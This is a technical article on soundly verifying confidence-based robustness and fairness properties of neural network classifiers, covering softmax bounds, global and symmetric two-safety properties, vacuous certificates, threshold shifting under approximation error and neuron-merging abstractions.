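# Sound over-approximation of neural networks for certifying confidence-based safety properties

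## Classifiers, confidence scores and sound verification

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set, including inputs that are never tested. Exact analysis often takes too much computation, and some networks contain functions that the proof tool cannot handle. Verifiers therefore often analyse an over-approximation, which is a simpler object that includes every behaviour of the network and possibly some that the network does not have. Over-approximations can be used to verify safety requirements that refer to a classifier's confidence, such as the rule that a credit-scoring network must not reverse a confident decision because of a tiny change in the applicant's data.

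### From an input to a confidence score

A feed-forward network passes a vector of numbers through a stack of layers. In Bollig's *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies an activation function to the result. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(v) = max(0, v), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. ReLU is linear on each side of 0, so the network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the output within each region is a linear function of the input plus a constant. One of Bollig's examples uses three hidden neurons to compute the larger of two numbers through the identity max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂.

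A classifier with n classes produces n raw scores, the logits z = (z₁, …, zₙ), and assigns the class with the largest one. Most classifiers then apply softmax, which turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

For z = (2, 0.5, 0), the exponentials are about 7.389, 1.649 and 1, and their sum is about 10.038. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives roughly (0.736, 0.164, 0.100). The confidence is the largest of these outputs, here 0.736. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) writes it as conf(f(x)). The formula does not guarantee that a classifier is right 73.6% of the time when its confidence is 0.736.

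Dividing numerator and denominator by exp(z₁) gives a second form, which Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, prefer because it is numerically more stable. For three classes it reads:

softmax(z)₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(z₂ − z₁) + exp(z₃ − z₁))

Softmax scores depend only on the differences between logits, so the logits (102, 100.5, 100) give the same three scores as (2, 0.5, 0). In both cases, the confidence depends on the gaps of 1.5 and 2 between the largest logit and the other two.

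### Perturbations and queries

Verifiers commonly represent the perturbations of an input x as a box. The box contains every x′ whose coordinates are each within a tolerance εᵢ of those of x, so |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ. For a small colour image of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 2/255 lets all the numbers change at once, each rising or falling by up to two of the 255 steps in its colour scale.

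A network is locally robust at x if class(f(x′)) = class(f(x)) for every x′ within the tolerance ε of x. Athavale and colleagues point out that local robustness guarantees nothing about inputs outside this neighbourhood and fails at any input close enough to a boundary between two classes. They therefore turn to properties that are defined over pairs of inputs and involve confidence.

A verifier receives a requirement as a query made up of an input condition, a network and an output condition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's yearly contest, where a query describes a violation of the requirement. If x belongs to class 1 of three, the robustness query is whether the box contains an x′ with z₂ ≥ z₁ or z₃ ≥ z₁. A tie counts as a violation, which is the cautious choice. The answer "unsat"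 (unsatisfiable) means that no such x′ exists, so the network is robust at x. The answer "sat" comes with a counterexample. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a query in the contest's language as satisfiable if some input to the given networks makes all its assertions true, which matches this usage.

A counterexample is easier for an outsider to check than an "unsat" answer. Anyone can run a counterexample through the network and look at the result, but an "unsat" covers infinitely many inputs, so anyone who relies on it has to trust the method that produced it. Because wrong verdicts matter so much, the competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and awards only 10 for a correct one.

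### Soundness, completeness and the larger set

The outputs that a network produces from one box of inputs form an irregular set whose exact boundary is hard to compute, so the verifier computes a simpler, larger set that contains it. If the larger set contains no unsafe outputs, the network is safe for these inputs. If the exact set contains an unsafe output, the network is unsafe. When unsafe outputs lie in the larger set but outside the exact one, the verifier finds a violation that the network never produces, called a spurious counterexample.

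Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, work through a network small enough to check by hand. Two inputs between 0 and 1 feed two hidden neurons, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), whose sum is the output. The output equals x₁ + max(x₁, x₂), so its true range is [0, 2]. Their over-approximation gives [0, 3]. It is wider because the second neuron's input, v = x₁ − x₂, can be negative or positive, and the analysis replaces the bent graph of the ReLU with a straight band that allows any value between v/2 and v/2 + 1.

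With these numbers, the analysis can prove that the output never exceeds 3.5, because the larger range stays within that limit and contains every output of the network. The network violates a limit of 1.5, since the input (1, 1) produces 2. It respects a limit of 2.5, but the analysis cannot confirm this. At (1, 1) the second neuron receives v = 0, where the ReLU gives 0 but the band allows 1, so the analysis allows an output of 3. A band half as thick, from v/2 to v/2 + 1/2, still contains the whole ReLU graph and lowers the upper bound to 2.5, which is just enough to prove the requirement. Both bands are sound, but the thinner one can prove more true statements.

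A verifier is sound if every "safe" verdict is true of the original network. It is complete if it can decide every query it accepts, so that its counterexamples are real for the model it received. A verifier that stops at one over-approximation is sound but incomplete. When the unsafe region intersects the over-approximation, the verifier must return "unknown" or refine the over-approximation and try again.

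SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool entered in VNN-COMP 2026, follows this plan. It first searches for a counterexample, then computes bounds, and returns "unknown" if the bounds do not suffice. It proved 544 queries in the regular track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, which keeps splitting a hard query into easier ones, proved 1,982. Some of the difference is due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. Another entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs among them, so its output range may be too small rather than too large. If that range avoids the unsafe region, SobolBox returns "unsat", a verdict labelled "high-confidence but unsound" in its own description. On the small network above, a sampled range of, say, [0.1, 1.9] would seem to confirm that the output never exceeds 1.95, when in fact it can.

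### What an exact answer costs

In principle, an algorithm can exactly answer any query with linear conditions about a ReLU network. Bollig proves this by splitting each ReLU with input v into two linear cases, where the output is 0 if v ≤ 0 and v if v > 0. The query then becomes a formula of linear real arithmetic, which is decidable.

The difficulty is the number of cases. Once each ReLU is fixed as on or off, the problem becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. But k ReLUs have up to 2ᵏ on/off patterns, about 10¹⁵ for a network with 50 of them. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a general-purpose solver may have to try every pattern. Katz and colleagues designed the solver in *Reluplex* (2017) to delay these case splits as long as possible, which helps in practice, but the worst case is still exponential.

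A better algorithm is unlikely to remove that worst case, because deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. A fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Wei and colleagues credit Katz and colleagues with the result. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) accepts the result but finds flaws in the earlier proofs. One flaw concerns the encoding of 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about true/false variables, as a network. Network inputs are real numbers, so a value such as 0.4 could solve the network's version of the problem without corresponding to any true/false assignment. Sälzer and Lange give a proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021); to show that the problem lies in NP, they guess the on/off pattern and solve the linear program that remains. A VNN-COMP benchmark encodes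 3-SAT formulas as networks with one hidden layer and adds a second output that is positive whenever an input is anything other than 0 or 1, so that the query can reject such inputs.

Verification remains hard even when the network's shape is restricted. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is hard for networks with two layers, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete for networks four neurons wide if their depth is not limited.

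These statements describe the worst case, and typical queries are easier. Ladner and colleagues include measurements on six image classifiers, with 10,000 robustness queries for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. α,β-CROWN resolved about 95% of the 60,000 queries within the limit, but on the worst of the six models 14.33% timed out. All six were trained with a method meant to make certification easier, so more queries would probably time out on ordinary networks of that size.

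### Why confidence is the awkward part

Logits are enough to answer questions about the class alone. The exponential function is increasing, so softmax keeps the logits in order, and a verifier can drop the softmax layer and compare the logits directly. Most verification work did this, and in 2023 Wei and colleagues still described formal reasoning about the softmax outputs themselves as "under-explored".

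A condition such as conf(f(x)) > κ, where κ is a confidence threshold, allows no such shortcut. In the example, raising the logit of the least likely class from 0 to 0.5 gives z = (2, 0.5, 0.5). The predicted class doesn't change, and the top gap, the largest logit minus the second largest, stays at 1.5. But the confidence falls from 0.736 to 0.691, so the condition no longer holds for κ = 0.7.

Verification tools that work well for ReLU networks handle exponentials poorly. Marabou, the solver that Athavale and colleagues used in 2024, accepts linear constraints, ReLUs, maxima, absolute values and disjunctions, and is guaranteed to terminate only if the functions are piecewise linear. Softmax is curved, so it cannot be split into finitely many linear cases, and Bollig's decidability theorem for ReLU networks does not extend to it. The query language VNN-LIB 2.0 has comparisons, addition,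 subtraction and multiplication, but no exponential. Users who want to ask about confidence therefore have to put softmax inside the network file, and the verifier may not be able to process it.

In 2024 Athavale and colleagues wrote that the leading verifiers did not support softmax. By 2026 this was out of date. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List that came third in the competition's regular track, supports softmax, and one of the competition's benchmarks consists of small vision transformers that contain it. PyRAT still replaces softmax with an over-approximation in the proof, and the main difference is that the tool builds this replacement instead of the user.

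Let f̂ denote that replacement. If f̂ is a set of bounds that always contains the true output, a "safe" verdict for f̂ also holds for f. If f̂ is a network that merely stays close to f, the verdict may not hold for f. Suppose a requirement applies to inputs with confidence above 0.7, and for the logits (2, 0.5, 0) f̂ computes 0.69 where f computes 0.736. The requirement applies to f at this input but not to f̂, so a verifier working on f̂ can complete its proof even if f violates the requirement there.

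## The confidence-based properties to be certified

Confidence thresholds entered robustness verification because no useful classifier can be robust at every input without some exemption. Local robustness compares one chosen input with its neighbours. The obvious way to cover a whole network is to compare every pair of nearby inputs, so that for all x and x′:

if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every i, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

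This is the plain form of global robustness. According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), researchers have not agreed on a definition, and several weaker properties are also called global robustness.

### Why the plain form fails

No network that assigns two different classes within a box of inputs satisfies the plain form. If input a is in one class and input b is in another, the straight line from a to b can be divided into steps that stay within the tolerance ε. The class must differ between the two ends of at least one step, and those two inputs are a counterexample. If a and b are 1 apart in every coordinate and ε is 0.001, at least one of the 1,000 steps breaks the property. A smaller ε increases the number of steps, but at least one of them still breaks the property. The only networks that satisfy it give every input the same class, and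 Athavale and colleagues call them "degenerate".

Some earlier fairness verifiers avoided the problem by grouping the inputs by categorical features and letting the class change only between groups. Athavale and colleagues point out that this excludes classifiers whose decisions depend only on continuous inputs, such as income.

A confidence threshold is less restrictive. On the boundary between two classes, two logits tie for the largest, so their softmax scores are equal. Since all the scores sum to 1, neither can exceed 1/2. The outputs of a ReLU network change continuously with the input, so confidence cannot jump to a high value right next to the boundary. With κ = 0.8, inputs on the boundary are exempt, and the property only requires that no input with confidence above 0.8 lie within ε of an input in another class.

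This works only if κ is at least 1/2. With the logits (5, 5, 0), each of the tied classes has a confidence of about 0.498. A threshold of 0.4 would still cover this point, and nearby inputs assigned to the other tied class would be counterexamples. With two classes, confidence never falls below 1/2, so κ = 1/2 exempts only exact ties.

### From malware filters to two-safety

The idea of protecting only confident decisions came from computer security. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) trained detectors for spam accounts and for websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers. Some features of such a website are easy to disguise. For example, its owner can rename a telltale hash function. Under their "high confidence" property, if the detector rates an item as malicious with probability at least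 0.98, no change to the easily disguised features, however large, may turn the verdict into "benign" while all other features stay fixed. The property protects only "malicious" verdicts, since an attacker gains nothing by making a harmless site look dangerous.

To enforce this, Chen and colleagues trained the detector to meet a stronger condition on its raw score, where 0 or above means malicious. If a sigmoid turns scores into probabilities, a probability of 0.98 corresponds to a score of ln(0.98/0.02) ≈ 3.89. So if altering the easily changed features never lowers the score by more than 3.89, any input classified as malicious with at least 0.98 confidence will still be classified as malicious after the change.

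In 2024 Athavale and colleagues carried the idea over to neural networks and to all classes. A network f is two-safe for confidence κ and tolerance ε if, for all x and x′:

cond(x, x′, ε) and conf(f(x)) > κ ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

Here cond is a relation between the two inputs that depends on the property. For robustness, it requires the two values of each feature i to differ by at most a tolerance εᵢ. The distance between two values of a categorical feature is 0 if they are equal and 1 otherwise, so a tolerance of 0.5 forces them to be equal.

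This is a two-safety property: a violation consists of two outputs that disagree, so a single run of the network can never show one. The property was later called "asymmetric" because the threshold applies to x and not to x′. However, the formula covers each pair in both orders, so for robustness, a nearby pair violates the property if the classes differ and at least one of the two confidences exceeds κ.

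The fairness property changes only cond, which now requires the sensitive features, such as gender, to differ and all other features to stay within their tolerances. If a credit network rejects one applicant with confidence above κ, it must also reject an applicant of another gender whose other data are nearly the same. As written, the definition requires all the sensitive features to differ at once. If both age and gender are sensitive, it does not cover two applicants of the same age, so a user who cares about each feature has to check them one at a time, as Athavale and colleagues did in their experiments. A network can also satisfy the property and still disadvantage a group through features that correlate with the sensitive one.

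Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, use a one-sided property of the same shape but measure confidence by the top gap. If the logit of class c exceeds all others by at least some margin m, no permitted perturbation may change the class. They compute the smallest m for which this holds. Their perturbations include shifting the image, changing its brightness and blackening a small square. They also define a version with a target class, for designers who can accept a perturbed dog being classified as a cat but not as a truck. A margin on the gap is equivalent to a threshold on confidence only when there are two classes, because with three or more, inputs with the same top gap can have different confidences.

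All these properties range over every input in the region, including images of pure noise. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) criticises this in the work of Chen and colleagues as "sound yet overly conservative". As evidence, it cites their experiments, in which a limit on how far a single feature can move the score held only for models that they had trained to satisfy it. Chen and colleagues have a good reason to cover every input, since attackers pick inputs that look unlike the test data. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen give a more practical reason, which is that nobody has a formal description of the meaningful images that a verifier could use to restrict the proof. A certificate for all inputs includes the meaningful ones, but a counterexample may be an input that would never occur.

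### The symmetric property

In 2026 Athavale and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement, in which both inputs must be confident:

|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every i, conf(f(x)) > κ and conf(f(x′)) > κ ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

If the asymmetric robustness property holds for a threshold κ, the symmetric one holds for every threshold κ′ ≥ κ. When two nearby inputs x and x′ both have confidence above κ′, conf(f(x)) also exceeds κ, so the asymmetric property guarantees that their classes agree.

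The symmetric property does not imply the asymmetric one. Consider a classifier with a single number x as input and logits (x, 0). It assigns class 1 when x is positive and class 2 when x is negative, with confidence 1/(1 + exp(−|x|)). Let κ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5. Confidence exceeds κ when |x| > ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.099, so confident inputs of different classes are more than 2.197 apart. Since no such pair lies within ε, the symmetric property holds. The inputs x = 1.1 and x′ = −0.4 are exactly 1.5 apart. The first is assigned class 1 with confidence about 0.7503, just above κ, and the second is assigned class 2 with confidence about 0.599. This pair violates the asymmetric property but not the symmetric one, which does not apply to it because 0.599 is below κ.

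In this example, the asymmetric property holds for tolerances up to ln 3 and the symmetric property for tolerances up to twice that. Part of this pattern is general. If the inputs are numbers in a box, the asymmetric property at tolerance ε/2 implies the symmetric property at ε. When two confident inputs are within ε of each other, their midpoint is also in the box and is within ε/2 of both. By the asymmetric property, the midpoint has the same class as each input, so the two inputs have the same class.

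A property similar to the symmetric one appeared earlier in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021), which adds an output ⊥ that means "no prediction". The paper requires any two inputs within ε of each other to receive the same class unless at least one of them receives ⊥. Its method bounds how fast each logit can change as the input moves. The network then answers only if no other logit can overtake the top one within a distance of ε/2, and the midpoint argument extends the guarantee to pairs within ε. The network is robust by construction because this rejection rule is based on how fast its logits can change. A fixed threshold κ is not, so a verifier has to check whether it is high enough.

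### Variants around a single input

Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, attach confidence conditions to local robustness. They fix an input x*, usually a test image, and let x range over its neighbours within ε. Write c for the class of x* and s(x) for the softmax score of class c at x. They define three properties:

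- Relaxed robustness: every x has class c or a confidence below κ.
- Strong robustness, with thresholds κ₁ > κ₂: if s(x*) ≥ κ₁, then every x has class c and s(x) > κ₂.
- Smoothness, with a limit τ: |s(x*) − s(x)| < τ for every x.

Because x* is fixed, a user can compute its scores in advance, and one more run of the network is enough to refute any of the three properties. They are therefore ordinary safety properties. Except when a confidence exactly equals κ, the symmetric property is equivalent to relaxed robustness around every x* with confidence above κ.

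Smoothness places no explicit condition on the predicted class. If s(x*) = 0.52 and τ = 0.1, the score can fall to 0.43, and another class may then have a higher score. But if s(x*) − τ is at least 1/2, the class cannot change, since a score above 1/2 is always the largest. Smoothness also forbids large increases in confidence, which the other properties permit.

The table applies the definitions to four changes, with κ = κ₁ = 0.8, κ₂ = 0.3 and τ = 0.4. Afzal and colleagues found the changes for the horse and ship images, using perturbations of at most 16/255. The dog examples are invented and use a network with only two classes, dog and cat.

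| Change from x* to x | Asymmetric | Symmetric | Relaxed | Strong | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse 0.856 → deer 0.241 (horse 0.204) | violation | allowed | allowed | violation | violation |
| ship 0.962 → ship 0.222 | allowed | allowed | allowed | violation | violation |
| dog 0.95 → cat 0.90 (dog 0.10) | violation | violation | violation | violation | violation |
| dog 0.60 → cat 0.55 (dog 0.45) | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

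### Whether unsure mistakes count

Afzal and colleagues ask whether a network should be called non-robust if all its misclassifications have low confidence, like the horse classified as a deer with a confidence of 0.241. Athavale and colleagues argued in 2026 that it often should not. In their example, a network classifies an image as a dog with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels makes it output "cat" with 60% confidence. If the system around the network rejects every output below 80%, it discards the wrong answer. They add that the asymmetric property may be too strong. For some settings, their tool proved the symmetric property but timed out on the asymmetric one, which does not show that the asymmetric property is false.

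The argument depends on the system rejecting low-confidence answers. A mail filter that delivers everything it does not flag will deliver a malicious message rated "benign" with 60% confidence. For such a filter, the pair is a successful attack, and the one-sided property of Chen and colleagues is the right one. The same applies to a lender whose software bases its decision on the larger score, regardless of its size. The system's acceptance threshold must also be at least κ, and an answer exactly at κ does not count as confident. If the verifier has proved the symmetric property for κ = 0.9 but the system accepts answers from 0.8 upwards, two accepted answers of 0.85 can still contradict each other.

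Rejecting answers can also cause harm. An attacker who can push confident answers below the threshold can send any number of cases to human reviewers or make a device stop responding. Strong robustness rules this out, but the symmetric property permits it, and so does the asymmetric property as long as the class stays the same, as with the ship whose score falls from 0.962 to 0.222.

The symmetric property is therefore enough if the system discards low-confidence answers with little harm. If the system acts on them, the asymmetric property is the better choice, although it still leaves decisions unprotected when confidence is below the threshold on both inputs.

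### Certificates that cover nothing

A network whose confidence never exceeds κ vacuously satisfies both global properties for every ε, because no pair meets their condition. The same loophole exists for networks that can abstain, and Leino and colleagues acknowledge that a network that always answers ⊥ meets their definition.

It takes very little to bring a network into this state. Dividing all its logits by a positive number T, the temperature, leaves their order unchanged, so every input keeps its class. But the confidences change. With two classes, confidence exceeds κ when the logit gap divided by T exceeds ln(κ/(1 − κ)), so the original gap must exceed

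T · ln(κ/(1 − κ))

For κ = 0.9, this is 2.20 at T = 1 and 4.39 at T = 2. The earlier classifier with logits (x, 0), for inputs between −4 and 4 and ε = 3, fails the asymmetric property at T = 1, because the input 2.3 has a confidence of about 0.909 and the input −0.7, at distance 3, lies in the other class. At T = 2 the classifier makes the same decisions but passes, because no input in the range reaches a confidence of 0.9.

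Two certificates with the same κ are thus comparable only if their confidences have the same scale. With two classes, a certificate for κ = 0.9 at T = 1 covers exactly the same inputs as one for κ = 0.75 at T = 2. With more classes, no exact conversion exists because the confidence depends on all the logit gaps. Measuring confidence by the top gap has the same problem, since halving the logits also halves the smallest margin m that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen would compute.

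In 2024 Athavale and colleagues conceded that a low-confidence network can be "vacuously safe", but argued that nobody wants an accurate network with low confidence, because it is miscalibrated, meaning its confidence does not match how often it is right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, a weighted average of the difference between confidence and accuracy. The maximum calibration error is the largest such difference. Other researchers work on reducing these errors, which Athavale and colleagues regard as a separate problem.

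This reply covers only some cases. A network that is right 70% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, yet it passes vacuously for every κ from 0.7 upwards. Calibration can even create the problem, because a common way to calibrate an overconfident network is to divide its logits by a temperature above 1, which lowers its confidence. Accurate answers with low confidence also occur in standard benchmarks. Afzal and colleagues show a handwritten 4 that a competition network classifies correctly with a confidence of only 23.56%. A small perturbation changes the answer to 9, with a confidence of 21.18%. Even at 55%, the lowest threshold in their experiments on relaxed robustness, this mistake would not count as a violation, although the network's confidence was almost as low when it was correct.

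A more direct safeguard is to look for an input whose confidence exceeds κ. Trying the test data takes little computation, and finding one such input rules out the vacuous case. In 2026 Athavale and colleagues ran a similar check on the centre points of the regions that their tool analyses. They found confident inputs for every benchmark except ACAS Xu, a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Their tool certified this network at thresholds as high as 0.99, but it is unknown whether any input in the region is that confident, since a failed search does not prove that there is none. They kept the result because the benchmark is widely used and complex enough to be a serious test.

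For a two-class network trained on German credit data, the 2024 experiments found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7. For a confidence of at least 0.75, Athavale and colleagues describe the network as "globally robust for all input distances". Taken literally, this implies that the network gives no input a confidence above 0.75. If it did, every other input, however distant, would have to share that input's class, but the counterexamples show that the network uses both classes. The largest tolerance tested was 1, so this conclusion depends on whether a distance of 1 spans the whole range of the inputs.

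A network with confident inputs can still pass trivially if it assigns every input to the same class. Athavale and colleagues also reported that their two-class networks for census and law-school data were safe for confidence values above 0.5. If this is true of every such value, it amounts to plain global robustness, because with two classes only exact ties have a confidence of 0.5. The walk argument then implies that each network assigns the same class to all inputs with the same categorical features. A useful check of the asymmetric property therefore needs a confident input and an input of a different class. A useful check of the symmetric property needs confident inputs from two classes, because a network that is confident about only one class cannot violate it.

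## When a proof about the replacement holds for the original

A "safe" verdict for f̂ also holds for f if every violation by f is also a violation by f̂. Let V be the set of inputs at which f violates its requirement, and V̂ the set of inputs at which f̂ violates the requirement that the verifier checks. If V is a subset of V̂ and the verifier proves that V̂ is empty, then V is empty too. The same argument works for a two-safety property, with V and V̂ as sets of input pairs.

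### Weaker premises and stronger conclusions

Most requirements have the form "if P then Q". An input violates such a requirement when P holds and Q fails. Suppose the verifier instead checks "if P̂ then Q̂", where P̂ is weaker than P (P implies P̂) and Q̂ is stronger than Q (Q̂ implies Q). For any input in V, the set of violations of the original requirement, P holds and Q fails, so P̂ holds and Q̂ fails. The input is therefore also in V̂, the set of violations of the replacement, so V̂ contains V. If P̂ were stronger than P or Q̂ weaker than Q, V̂ could exclude some of the violations in V.

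The same rule covers longer requirements. "If P then Q" means "P is false, or Q is true", so weakening P strengthens the "P is false" part. Afzal and colleagues write relaxed robustness with such an "or". They build requirements from simple conditions with "and" and "or", and replace each confidence condition with a stronger one that is easier to check. They prove by induction that this makes the whole requirement stronger. Their induction adds one confidence condition at a time, so it misses requirements that join two compound conditions, such as "(A and B) or (C and D)", which their grammar allows. The proof extends easily to these, because if Â implies A and B̂ implies B, then "Â and B̂" implies "A and B", and "Â or B̂" implies "A or B", even when A and B are themselves compound.

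*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines f̂ as a sound abstraction of f for a given requirement if f satisfies the requirement whenever f̂ does. This definition is looser than containment. It even admits every f̂ that violates the requirement, since such an f̂ can never produce a false "safe" verdict. But checking this definition directly requires already knowing whether f is safe, so in practice proving soundness requires a relation between f̂ and f that holds at every input.

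### Three kinds of replacement

Three such relations are common, and each has its own transfer rule. A small network with one input x between 0 and 1 can illustrate them all:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x)

On this range the output is 5x, so it never exceeds 5.

If f̂(x) is a set of values that always includes f(x), a "safe" verdict for f̂ also holds for f under the same requirement. In the example, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1 and contributes between 0 and 3 to the output, so replacing the neuron with this range gives f̂(x) = [2x, 2x + 3]. The largest value in any of these sets is 5, which proves that f never exceeds 6. None of the sets contains a negative value, so f is also never negative.

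If the replacement's output is never below the original's, so that f̂(x) ≥ f(x) for every permitted x, then any upper limit on f̂ is also an upper limit on f. A network that computes 8x meets this condition. It is enough to prove that f never exceeds 10, but it can't be used to prove any lower limit on f. For example, at x = 1, f̂ is at least 7, but f is only 5.

If a replacement network f̂(x) is known to differ from f(x) by at most e, the user has to tighten the requirement by e, so "f is at most c" becomes "f̂ is at most c − e". For example, a network that computes 4.5x is within 0.5 of f and never exceeds 4.8, but f does, so a proof that used 4.8 as the limit for both would wrongly certify f. Lowering the network's limit to 4.3 prevents this error, because 4.5x exceeds 4.3 near x = 1. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the same procedure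 for systems in general, in which the user adapts the specification to the distance between the system and its abstraction and builds a closer abstraction if the result is unsatisfactory.

The error e must also come from a proof. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) replaces curved activation functions with linear pieces and bounds the network's error by a weighted sum of the individual errors. With one hidden layer, the weights in this sum can be the neurons' outgoing weights. If two neurons with outgoing weights 3 and 1 have errors of at most 0.01 and 0.02, the output error is at most 3 · 0.01 + 1 · 0.02 = 0.05. An error in the first neuron counts three times as much, so extra linear pieces are more useful there. The method gave narrower output bounds than a uniform allocation on networks with 20 to 22,000 parameters because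 it fits the pieces to the particular network.

### Shifting a confidence threshold

For confidence, suppose that f̂ never overestimates and that its error is at most b:

conf(f̂(x)) ≤ conf(f(x)) ≤ conf(f̂(x)) + b

Athavale and colleagues aim for a replacement of this kind in their 2024 method, with a b of about 0.17 for three classes. How a threshold has to move depends on whether the condition is a premise or a conclusion:

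| Condition on f | Replacement as a premise | Replacement as a conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| conf(f(x)) > κ | conf(f̂(x)) > κ − b | conf(f̂(x)) > κ |
| conf(f(x)) ≥ κ | conf(f̂(x)) ≥ κ − b | conf(f̂(x)) ≥ κ |
| conf(f(x)) ≤ κ | conf(f̂(x)) ≤ κ | conf(f̂(x)) ≤ κ − b |

A premise must hold for f̂ wherever it holds for f. Since f̂ underestimates confidence by at most b, conf(f(x)) > κ implies conf(f̂(x)) ≥ conf(f(x)) − b > κ − b, so the premise's threshold must drop by b. A conclusion must hold for f wherever it holds for f̂. If conf(f̂(x)) ≥ κ, then conf(f(x)) ≥ κ, because f̂ never overestimates confidence. But conf(f̂(x)) ≤ κ only guarantees conf(f(x)) ≤ κ + b, so proving conf(f(x)) ≤ κ requires showing that conf(f̂(x)) ≤ κ − b.

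With κ = 0.7 and b = 0.05, the shifted premise is conf(f̂(x)) > 0.65. The earlier input, for which f computes a confidence of 0.736 and f̂ computes 0.69, satisfies this premise but not the unshifted one, conf(f̂(x)) > 0.7.

Adding b instead of subtracting it makes the problem worse, because the premise becomes conf(f̂(x)) > 0.75. Since f̂ never overestimates the confidence, this premise excludes every input to which f gives a confidence between 0.7 and 0.75, and it may exclude others up to 0.8. A proof with threshold t for f̂ supports the threshold t + b for f, so this one supports a certificate for 0.8, although the user asked for 0.7.

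The shift accounts only for the premise. For a two-safety property, f̂ and f must also assign the same classes, which needs a separate argument.

If a pair of inputs is a counterexample to the shifted property for f̂, then conf(f̂(x)) > κ − b, and so conf(f(x)) > κ − b. If f also assigns the two inputs to different classes, the pair refutes the property of f at the threshold κ − b, but perhaps not at κ. Athavale and colleagues describe such a counterexample as a violation for a confidence between κ − b and κ. This is slightly too narrow, because conf(f(x)) may also be above κ, and then the pair refutes the original requirement.

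Running f on the pair settles the question. Athavale and colleagues did this for a three-class network trained on data from COMPAS, a system that judges and parole officers use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They reported that the network was fair across ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.999, which corresponds to 0.828 after the shift. On a counterexample that their tool found, the original network had a confidence of 0.969. They concluded that the network is unfair at thresholds below 0.969 and left the range from 0.969 to 0.999 undecided.

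### Merging neurons

The network that computes 8x comes from a general construction in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019). The construction shrinks a ReLU network by merging neurons in the same layer so that the output is never lower than the original network's. In the simplest case, the merged neuron takes the larger of the two incoming weights on each connection and the sum of the two outgoing weights.

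The two neurons of the example have incoming weights 1 and 2 and outgoing weights 3 and 1. They merge into one neuron with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 4:

f̂(x) = 4·ReLU(2x) = 8x

The merge has two steps. Raising the first neuron's incoming weight from 1 to 2 increases the output from 5x to 8x. Both neurons then compute the same value, so one neuron with outgoing weight 3 + 1 can replace them without changing the output further. All of the error comes from the first step. *DeepAbstract* (2020) instead merges neurons that behave similarly on some inputs. This can keep the error small, but it does not guarantee that the output never falls, so applying a proof about the merged network to the original requires a bound on the error.

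At x = 1, the merge raises the output from 5 to 8. The requirement "at most 10" holds for f̂ and therefore for f. The requirement "at most 6" fails for f̂ at x = 1, but f(1) is 5, so this counterexample is spurious.

The first of the construction's two conditions is that raising either neuron's value must never lower the output. With outgoing weights −3 and 1, the original network would output −3x + 2x = −x, but the merged network would output (−3 + 1) · 2x = −4x, which is lower. Elboher and colleagues therefore split each neuron before merging, into copies with the same incoming weights. Each copy keeps only the outgoing connections through which raising its value moves the final output in one direction. When copies that lower the output are merged, the result takes the smaller incoming weight instead of the larger one. The 2019 method also separates positive from negative outgoing weights,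 so it can need four copies of a neuron. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) needs only two.

The second condition is that the values entering the merged neurons are nonnegative. Elboher and colleagues state their lemma for every input, but they justify the step in a figure caption by noting that the incoming values are ReLU outputs. In the first hidden layer, the incoming values are the network's inputs, which can be negative. Suppose the incoming weights are −1 and −2, the outgoing weights are still 3 and 1, and x = −1. The original output is 3 · 1 + 1 · 2 = 5. The merged neuron takes the larger incoming weight, −1, so its network outputs 4 · 1 = 4, and a bound of "at most 4" proved for the merged network at this input would not hold for f. Liu and colleagues' lemma needs the same condition.

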